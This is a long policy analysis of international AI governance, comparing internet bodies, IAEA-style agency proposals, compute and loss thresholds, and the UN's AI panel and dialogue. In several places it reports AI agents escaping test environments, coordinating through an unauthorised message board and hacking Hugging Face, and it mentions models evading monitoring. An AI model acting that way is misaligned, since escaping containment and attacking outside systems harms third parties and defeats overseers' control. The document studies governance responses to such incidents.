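A network that abandons the shared protocol sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, because its customers can no longer reach the other network, so nobody needs to inspect it. But a developer that skips testing while its rival tests raises its payoff from 3 to 5, because it reaches customers months earlier. If the rival also skips testing, the developer still does better by skipping, getting 1 instead of 0. Both developers therefore skip testing, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both tested.

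Voluntary standards have handled the internet's problems of this kind less well. Attackers often flood a target with traffic that carries a forged return address. Since 2000 the IETF has recommended that networks block such traffic. But a network that pays to do this mainly protects other networks' customers, and many networks still don't do it.

ICANN has avoided acting as an enforcer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working. This was sensible, because countries might stop relying on a shared address system if others could use it against them. A body governing dangerous AI, however, would sometimes have to prevent a system from operating.

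A defender of the internet model could reply that the scores are too pessimistic. If an untested model might cause a disaster that also ruined its developer, the reward for skipping tests might be 2 instead of 5. Each developer would then prefer to test, provided it trusted the other to do the same. Internet-style bodies are good at sharing information, which could build that trust. But this works only if developers agree that the danger is real and can check what their rivals are doing, and neither is assured for frontier AI.

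### What the technical bodies left to others

The IETF and ICANN never governed most of the harm people do online. In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), the political scientist Joseph Nye placed them within a much larger set of institutions that also dealt with crime, espionage, war, privacy and censorship. He found that rules on domain names and technical standards were far stronger than those on espionage or online content, and he did not expect a single regime to cover all these issues soon.

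Governments had to deal with cybercrime through treaties, one adopted by the Council of Europe in 2001 and another by the UN in 2024. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly was still expressing concern about surveillance and disinformation and appealing to governments and companies. Kerry and colleagues concede that networks have spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to an internet designed without enough of either.

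Technical bodies can limit surveillance through the design of their protocols. In 2014 the IETF declared mass surveillance an attack that its protocols should make harder, and TLS 1.3 encrypts more of each connection than earlier versions did. Someone tapping a cable therefore learns less, but a government can still demand the data from the company at the other end.

These bodies may also have lasted because they kept to narrow tasks. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that AI is the latest stage in the development of connected chips, networks, data and software, so regulating it as a whole would mean controlling the entire digital system. Mueller would instead address particular problems in particular applications. This makes sense for a misleading medical chatbot but not for dangers that come from the model itself. Governments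 could also regulate the few most capable models without controlling every computer.

### A few companies and many absent countries

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, while only a few companies develop frontier AI. If those companies supplied most of the experts in an IETF-style group, its rough consensus might be little more than an agreement among them. Outsiders could object but would often lack the computing power and access to models needed to test the companies' claims.

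Concentration can also make enforcement easier. In 2017 Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, concluded that the security company Symantec had certified websites as genuine without checking them properly. They planned for their browsers to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business within months. Cloud companies could similarly refuse computing power to an AI developer that broke safety rules. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services and also develop AI or invest in its developers, so they would be enforcing the rules against themselves, their partners and their rivals.

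Open participation does not give everyone equal influence. Joining an IETF mailing list is free, but following a technical argument for four years requires an engineer whose employer will pay for the time. The General Assembly's resolution calls for measures to help developing countries, particularly African ones, take part in internet governance. UN DESA's experts list travel, interpretation, poor internet connections and a lack of institutional capacity among the barriers.

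The Forum's supporters can point to more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, which let people take part without flying to an international meeting. A UN agency gives each government a vote, but citizens whose government ignores them may have no voice. In Dubai, an American industry association complained that only governments had a real voice in the ITU. The association represented technology companies, which stood to lose influence, but free-speech campaigners shared its concern.

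### Where the precedent fits AI

AI agents built by different companies need common ways to identify themselves and exchange requests. Developers have good reason to agree on these, because an agent that cannot work with other companies' software is less useful. An IETF-style group would suit this work, as well as work on technical labels that show whether AI made an image, at least among companies that want their labels to be readable everywhere.

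A common format for incident reports is another good candidate. It might include the model's version, the date, what went wrong and how serious it was. For example, it would help aviation authorities notice if control towers with similar errors all used the same model. But companies could agree on a format and still not file reports, because a company that discloses an embarrassing failure suffers most of the harm while its competitors learn from it. Governments would probably have to make reporting compulsory.

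The same distinction applies to the IETF's work on AI. In 2025 it set up a group to write a standard that lets website owners state whether AI companies may use their content. Everyone benefits if software can read the same signal, but a company that wants the content for training may gain by ignoring it.

Internet governance is a poor precedent for deciding whether a dangerous AI model may be released, limiting the computing power used to train it, or inspecting how well a developer protects its weights. A company or country could gain by cheating on any of these, so someone must be able to detect and penalize cheating. Engineers could still write the tests and security standards that an inspector would use.

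### The four questions

1. The mandates of the IETF and ICANN give them no authority over the developer of a general-purpose model. A developer may follow IETF protocols so that its products work with others. The Forum can discuss developers but cannot direct them.

2. The IETF has no member states, but engineers from the United States and China take part. Both governments have seats on ICANN's advisory committee and can attend the Forum.

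3. None of the three can bind states. ICANN can enforce its contracts with companies that run or sell domain names, including by ending them. The IETF does not police the use of its standards, and the Forum adopts no rules to enforce.

4. The IETF's group on AI and website content began work in early 2025 and missed its first target of August that year. Even a successful standard would be voluntary. ICANN has no rule on AI models, and the Forum has discussed AI for years without having the power to make one.

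## Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one

A body modelled on those that govern the internet can write a rule on testing AI models, but it cannot catch a developer that ignores the rule. People who want an international body to catch violators usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants in most of the world. AI has no such agency, so the case for creating one depends heavily on how well the nuclear model would suit AI.

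### From a forum to an inspectorate

In 2018 the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation that would host discussions and write standards. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something like the IAEA. Under their proposal, an international authority would inspect systems above some level of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict their deployment.

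In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) lists the Pope among the early supporters of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear one, but concedes that nobody had a substantive plan at the time. The UN's advisory body on AI later considered an agency but did not recommend one for the time being.

Later proposals are more detailed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main ones and proposes its own treaty. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits through their international network, which could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would therefore have some of the powers that OpenAI's founders wanted for a single authority.

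In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a stricter draft agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track the chips used for them.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its statute requires it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve military purposes. Its inspectors work mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and in return they can obtain peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons and do not have to open all their nuclear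 material to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

Each government declares its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA and reports changes, and inspectors check the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 516 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so this gap would be worrying but might be a measurement error. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

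Inspectors who only check a government's accounts of its nuclear material cannot find a plant it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and take environmental samples. Governments can choose whether to accept it.

If a state breaks its obligations, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more. The board reported the case in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

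### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

| Step | AI equivalent | Where it holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
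| Bargain | Access to advanced chips in return for inspection | Few companies can make the chips | The leading AI states need the offer least |
| Declaration | Developers report large training runs and data centres | The largest sites are hard to hide | Smaller or scattered training runs are easier to hide |
| Accounting | A register of chips | Chips are physical and countable | A copied model leaves no gap in the accounts |
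| Inspection | Auditors visit data centres and test models | They can check where chips are and whether they are in use | No test can certify that a model is safe |
| Referral | The agency reports violations to the Security Council | The procedure already exists | The United States and China both have a veto |

The bargain is the most attractive part of the analogy. Belfield proposes barring countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

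But NPT inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, which already have the technology. This is the biggest gap in the analogy. China might also see conditions on chips as American export controls under another name. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, criticises such controls as zero-sum and calls for a framework centred on the UN. The Soviet Union was similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

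Declarations would work well as long as the most capable models need enormous data centres. Belfield estimates that by 2030 one training run could use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. That estimate depends on developers continuing to improve models mainly by using more computing power in concentrated sites. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. Far more organisations could then afford to train it, and could do so without anyone noticing.

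Material accounting is the part of the nuclear model that transfers least well to AI. Stealing plutonium shrinks a plant's stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original and all the chips in place. Hatz reports that specialists in controlling computing power see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Chips also differ from nuclear fuel because training does not use them up. A data centre could run a permitted chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next, so an agency would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

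Inspectors would also lack an equivalent of the 8 kg figure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model's score can change considerably with the wording of the test, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

### Choosing a trigger

An agency that cannot measure danger directly needs another way to decide which models to examine. Most treaty proposals use the number of calculations in a training run. Scholefield and colleagues collect the proposed thresholds. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

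| Proposal or law | Oversight starts at (operations) | GPT-4's training compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 20,000 times as large |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | 200 times as large |
| Trager and co-authors' certification plan | 10²⁴ | 20 times as large |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Twice as large |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Twice as large |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | One-fifth as large |

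The lowest threshold would cover a huge number of fairly ordinary models, and all four international proposals would have covered GPT-4. Most of the proposed agencies would therefore need far more inspectors than one that dealt only with frontier models.

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next pieces of text. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could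 understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI said that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

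The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which feedback trains the model to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5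 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

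The figures on GPT-4.5 and o3 are strong evidence against using loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan's extra measures are more relevant to the danger but harder to define, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

Even comparing losses between companies requires a neutral party. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more pieces than OpenAI does. If two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, the one that splits it into 10 pieces has a loss of 1.2 per piece and the one that splits it into 15 has 0.8. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to the limit than they were. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies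 would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own code, which competitors could train on if OpenAI shared it.

A neutral body could keep a secret test text and run the test on each company's models. It would need access to those models, but not the power to inspect data centres or license anything. Such an agency would fill a gap, though it would be much more modest than the one OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023.

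Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) instead proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and counting doubtful cases towards the limit. An auditor would then need detailed access to a company's internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators who would check safety practices and report incidents. They would be the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, but Anthropic is inviting them and could presumably ask them to leave.

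In its November statement, OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman had asked countries to adopt shared standards, but in November OpenAI asked the companies to agree among themselves.

### Dividing the work among four institutions

The IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear energy. For AI, Ho and colleagues would give these jobs to separate bodies. They propose a scientific commission, a governance organisation, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project.

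The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI for countries the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines. It could offer access to its models as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. But a model capable enough to be a good reward might also be dangerous if it spread. Many of the poorest countries would also need electricity, internet connections and trained staff before they could use it.

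The AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers the computing power and access to advanced models they need to study safety. Companies might refuse that access, and the project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous models.

Dividing the work would mean that the inspector didn't also have to promote the industry it inspects, and governments could start with the least controversial parts. But it would also weaken the bargain in which countries accept inspections in return for benefits. The IAEA can offer technical help itself, whereas a separate AI inspectorate would depend on the Collaborative, or on countries that export chips, to provide the benefits.

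### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a different kind of body in 2023, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, mostly countries, rather than companies or data centres. Each government would regulate its own developers of civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether its laws and enforcement met international standards, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Member states would then ban imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

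Suppose auditors find that a country has a good AI law but its regulator has never examined the largest developer. The organisation gives the government a year to correct this. The government refuses because it wants the developer to catch up with foreign rivals, so the country loses its certificate. The country exports $10 billion a year in AI services and $40 billion in goods that its factories make with AI. Certified countries buy 60% of both, so the ban puts $30 billion of trade at risk. Other exporters, which may have no interest in AI policy, have a strong reason to press the government to send in its regulator.

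The pressure depends on all the importers enforcing the ban. If one large economy that buys half of the $30 billion ignores it, the country risks losing only $15 billion in sales. The ban is also much harder to enforce on goods than on services. A member state can tell its companies not to buy from a foreign chatbot provider, but a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used AI to design a car part. The country might also challenge the ban at the WTO, although an agreed international standard would help the importers defend it.

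The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is an example of how this could work. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with them as risky. Ho and colleagues note that many states adopt its standards without being full members. But it is easier to list small countries than large ones. In 2025 the blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

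Certification is much less intrusive than an IAEA-style inspectorate, because foreign inspectors would not have to enter a company's data centres. That makes it easier for governments to accept, but the organisation would learn less. It could certify a country whose regulator followed every procedure and still misjudged a dangerous model. Belfield regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, so an organisation might begin by checking countries' laws and later add inspections of particular sites.

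### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the leading powers would refuse to join. The United States already rejects global governance of AI, and neither the IAEA model nor certification would achieve much without American participation. Supporters can reply that such positions change. One study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading, and that there is no comparable shared understanding about AI.

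Critics add that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on nuclear danger after Hiroshima. Belfield answers that independent tests of frontier models will produce the missing evidence. They may well, but a test showing that a model can find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks could also make a government want the model more.

Verification is the next difficulty, because states fear that others will cheat and that inspectors will take commercial or military secrets. Hatz cites research by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. This is a reasonable hope for very large training runs, but not for stolen models, which a thief could run on far fewer chips than their training required.

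AI may also change faster than an agency can. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the additional protocol came 40 years after the agency's founding. Belfield expects an AI equivalent to take years or decades. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

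Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have members review the threshold at least once a year, which now looks slow. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly meet that often, so they would have to let technical staff change the thresholds, as the EU's AI Act does.

The danger that somebody abuses the agency's power is greatest in proposals that also create an international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would allow only such a laboratory to train models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Bilge sets the limit at 10²³. Whoever controlled the laboratory would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitor to check them, and thieves would need to break into only one place to steal it.

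Supporters can answer that a few companies already have much of this power and no public body chose them. This is a good argument for supervising the companies, but a weaker one for replacing them with a monopoly. An agency that certifies countries or runs tests would not need to own any models, so a government that captured it would gain much less.

### The four questions

1. An agency modelled on the IAEA would have authority over the developers of general-purpose models, which is its main advantage over the existing bodies. Under certification, each developer's own government would have that authority. OpenAI's proposed limits would apply only to companies that accept them.

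2. None of these bodies exists, so none has members. The United States opposes global governance of AI, and a plan that uses chips as a reward would be hard to sell to China.

3. A treaty could give an agency power to bind states and inspect, but the Security Council could not punish the United States or China against their will. Certification would rely on trade bans by member states. The companies' November proposals are voluntary, and OpenAI's names nobody to check compliance.

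4. Eight years after Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal, no dedicated agency of this kind has produced a rule, because governments have not created one. The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the NPT took effect almost 13 years after that.

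## The UN's choice of a panel and a dialogue

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI. One of its tasks was to consider what a new international AI agency might do and when the world might need one. A year later it recommended lighter institutions instead, and governments accepted only some of those. The UN created a panel of scientists who summarise research on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can regulate companies or states.

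### What the advisory body found

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) describes gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

The advisory body measured representation in seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the declarations from the British and South Korean AI summits. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 states had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, but none of the 29 in its Western group.

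The sample makes the gap look wider than it was, because it leaves out UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's own resolutions on AI. Several of the seven initiatives were also never meant to include every country. But China, the second-largest AI power, had joined only two of them, the G20's principles and the British summit's declaration.

The advisory body counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, all non-binding. Agencies had written these documents without a common strategy, and each agency deals with its own part of government. UNESCO works with education ministries and ITU with telecommunications ministries, so one country could easily support different positions on AI in the two agencies.

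Implementation suffered because promises were voluntary and money was short. The advisory body estimated that giving poorer countries basic access to training, computing power and data would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year. One UN development fund it examined had received $83,155 from the private sector since 2017.

It made seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
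| Scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports on new dangers |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year, partly to share information on serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share expertise and computing power |
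| Global fund | Pay for computing, data and models in countries that lack them |
| Data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI |
| AI office | Support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work |

### Why it did not recommend an agency

The advisory body found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and it confined itself to what the UN could achieve within a year. It also concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce. People it consulted said that states would first have to accept obligations by treaty. It doubted the nuclear comparison, partly because AI weapons may be cheap to build and easy to hide.

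An agency would need a treaty that binds states to carry out inspections, but it could write safety standards and receive reports of incidents without one. The advisory body included both in its own list of possible functions. Governments could add verification later.

The advisory body admitted that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. It named three developments that could justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question.

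### What governments built

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to create the panel and the dialogue but not the AI office. They asked the secretary-general for options for voluntary financing instead of setting up the global fund. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, settled how the two bodies would work.

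The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appoints them on the secretary-general's recommendation after an open call. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs as needed. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain how a safeguard fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one. The panel reviews existing research and has no right to demand information from developers.

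The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference. The Assembly's list of subjects includes safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models and the needs of developing countries. The list leaves out incident sharing, which the advisory body had wanted. The Dialogue is a discussion forum and, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, produces no binding outputs. Its two co-chairs write a summary.

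Neither body may deal with military AI. The UN secretariat has to support both "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Companies are an awkward source of funding for a panel that assesses their products, although donors must disclose their contributions.

The United States let this resolution pass by consensus but demanded a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links to a Russian state-owned bank.

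### What the two bodies have produced

The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and has since begun to publish briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one brief describes how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief gave governments a common account of the incident within about two months, from a source no single government controls. This is probably the panel's most useful work so far, but it depends on what companies and outside researchers choose to disclose.

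Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, also leads the International AI Safety Report. That should help the two assessments avoid needless contradictions, but it makes each a weaker check on the other.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This considerably narrowed the representation gap, but the format left little time for negotiation. A three-minute statement from each delegation would have taken more than eight hours in total.

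On 8 September the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries benefit.
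- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would have to change its policy to accept all four. Work on child protection has gone furthest, since France, Spain and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, have formed a coalition on it. The co-chairs reported no agreement on where governance should sit. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that in their summary the co-chairs acknowledged disagreement about what such governance should cover, what should come first and which "institutional forms" it should take.

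The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue or change both bodies. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as the inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum that all of them will accept.

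### What governments want from the UN

The United States opposes any central role for the UN. In February 2026 its representative told the Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The same month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

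The United States has not always held this position. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration still sees some use in cooperation. In June 2026 the State Department official Jacob Helberg described talks with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington might therefore accept an arrangement limited to particular dangers more readily than an organisation with a general mandate.

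China supports both UN bodies and wants them to focus on development. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The G77, with which China often speaks, called for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in AI governance. Neither position includes an offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspection.

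The EU's priorities are human rights and the panel's scientific independence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements that governments made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, whereas the joint statement by the G77 and China never mentioned human rights. Access to technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. The governments said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

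A majority of states might therefore vote for a UN body that spreads access to AI, but a body that restrains AI would need a different bargain. Poorer countries could accept safety rules in return for computing power and models. Most of these are under American or Chinese control, so the bargain would need the support of at least one of those governments.

### The Security Council and the call from Barbados

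France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and convened ministers on 23 September to discuss frontier AI. This was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

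Bengio addressed the Council, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to establish common testing standards. Altman warned that people "could lose control of the future to AI".

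Kratsios replied that such worries were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. Two American companies had asked governments to set common rules, and their own government had refused. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), an article for China's state news agency, reports that Russia took a nearly as restrictive position, saying that each state should decide how humans control AI and that international dialogue should take place among governments and by consensus. France wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a single set of global safety standards.

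The companies' appeals would be more convincing if they had taken a larger part in the UN's work. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the panel and the Dialogue, said that technology companies had called for governments to act together but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

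Guterres went further in Barbados on 23 November, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

### Whether the agency question is open again

A framework could have independent oversight without an agency. National regulators could review each other's work, or experts could examine companies' evidence. But someone would have to check compliance, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to do that.

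The case for an agency is stronger than it was in 2024. The advisory body's first condition for reconsidering one was the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain, and in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. That incident seems to meet the condition. A sceptic could answer that investigators traced the agents to their developer and that one escape does not show that better containment would fail, but the condition requires only the prospect of such systems.

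Its political reason for caution has also become stronger. In 2024 governments had little interest in creating an agency, and by 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading developers, openly opposed one. The General Assembly could create an oversight body by majority vote, much as it appointed the panel, but that body could not enter an American laboratory without American consent. Oweke called winning over the United States "an extremely uphill task".

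The timetable is also difficult. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do nearly all the work. The obvious occasion is the review of the Compact in September 2027, two months before the deadline set in Barbados. Oweke thinks the review might give the panel and the Dialogue more power to develop norms, though it could slip into 2028.

A system for reporting AI incidents looks more achievable than an inspectorate. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN could detect incidents and share information about them, so that countries would not each have to build their own system. The panel's brief on the July escape suggests that governments would use such information. A reporting system would leave prevention to others, but it could later supply the evidence for an agency.

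### Agreements outside the UN

Governments and companies have meanwhile made their more specific commitments outside the UN, at AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But the countries endorsing each summit's statement have varied. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the British summit's declaration but not the ministerial statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

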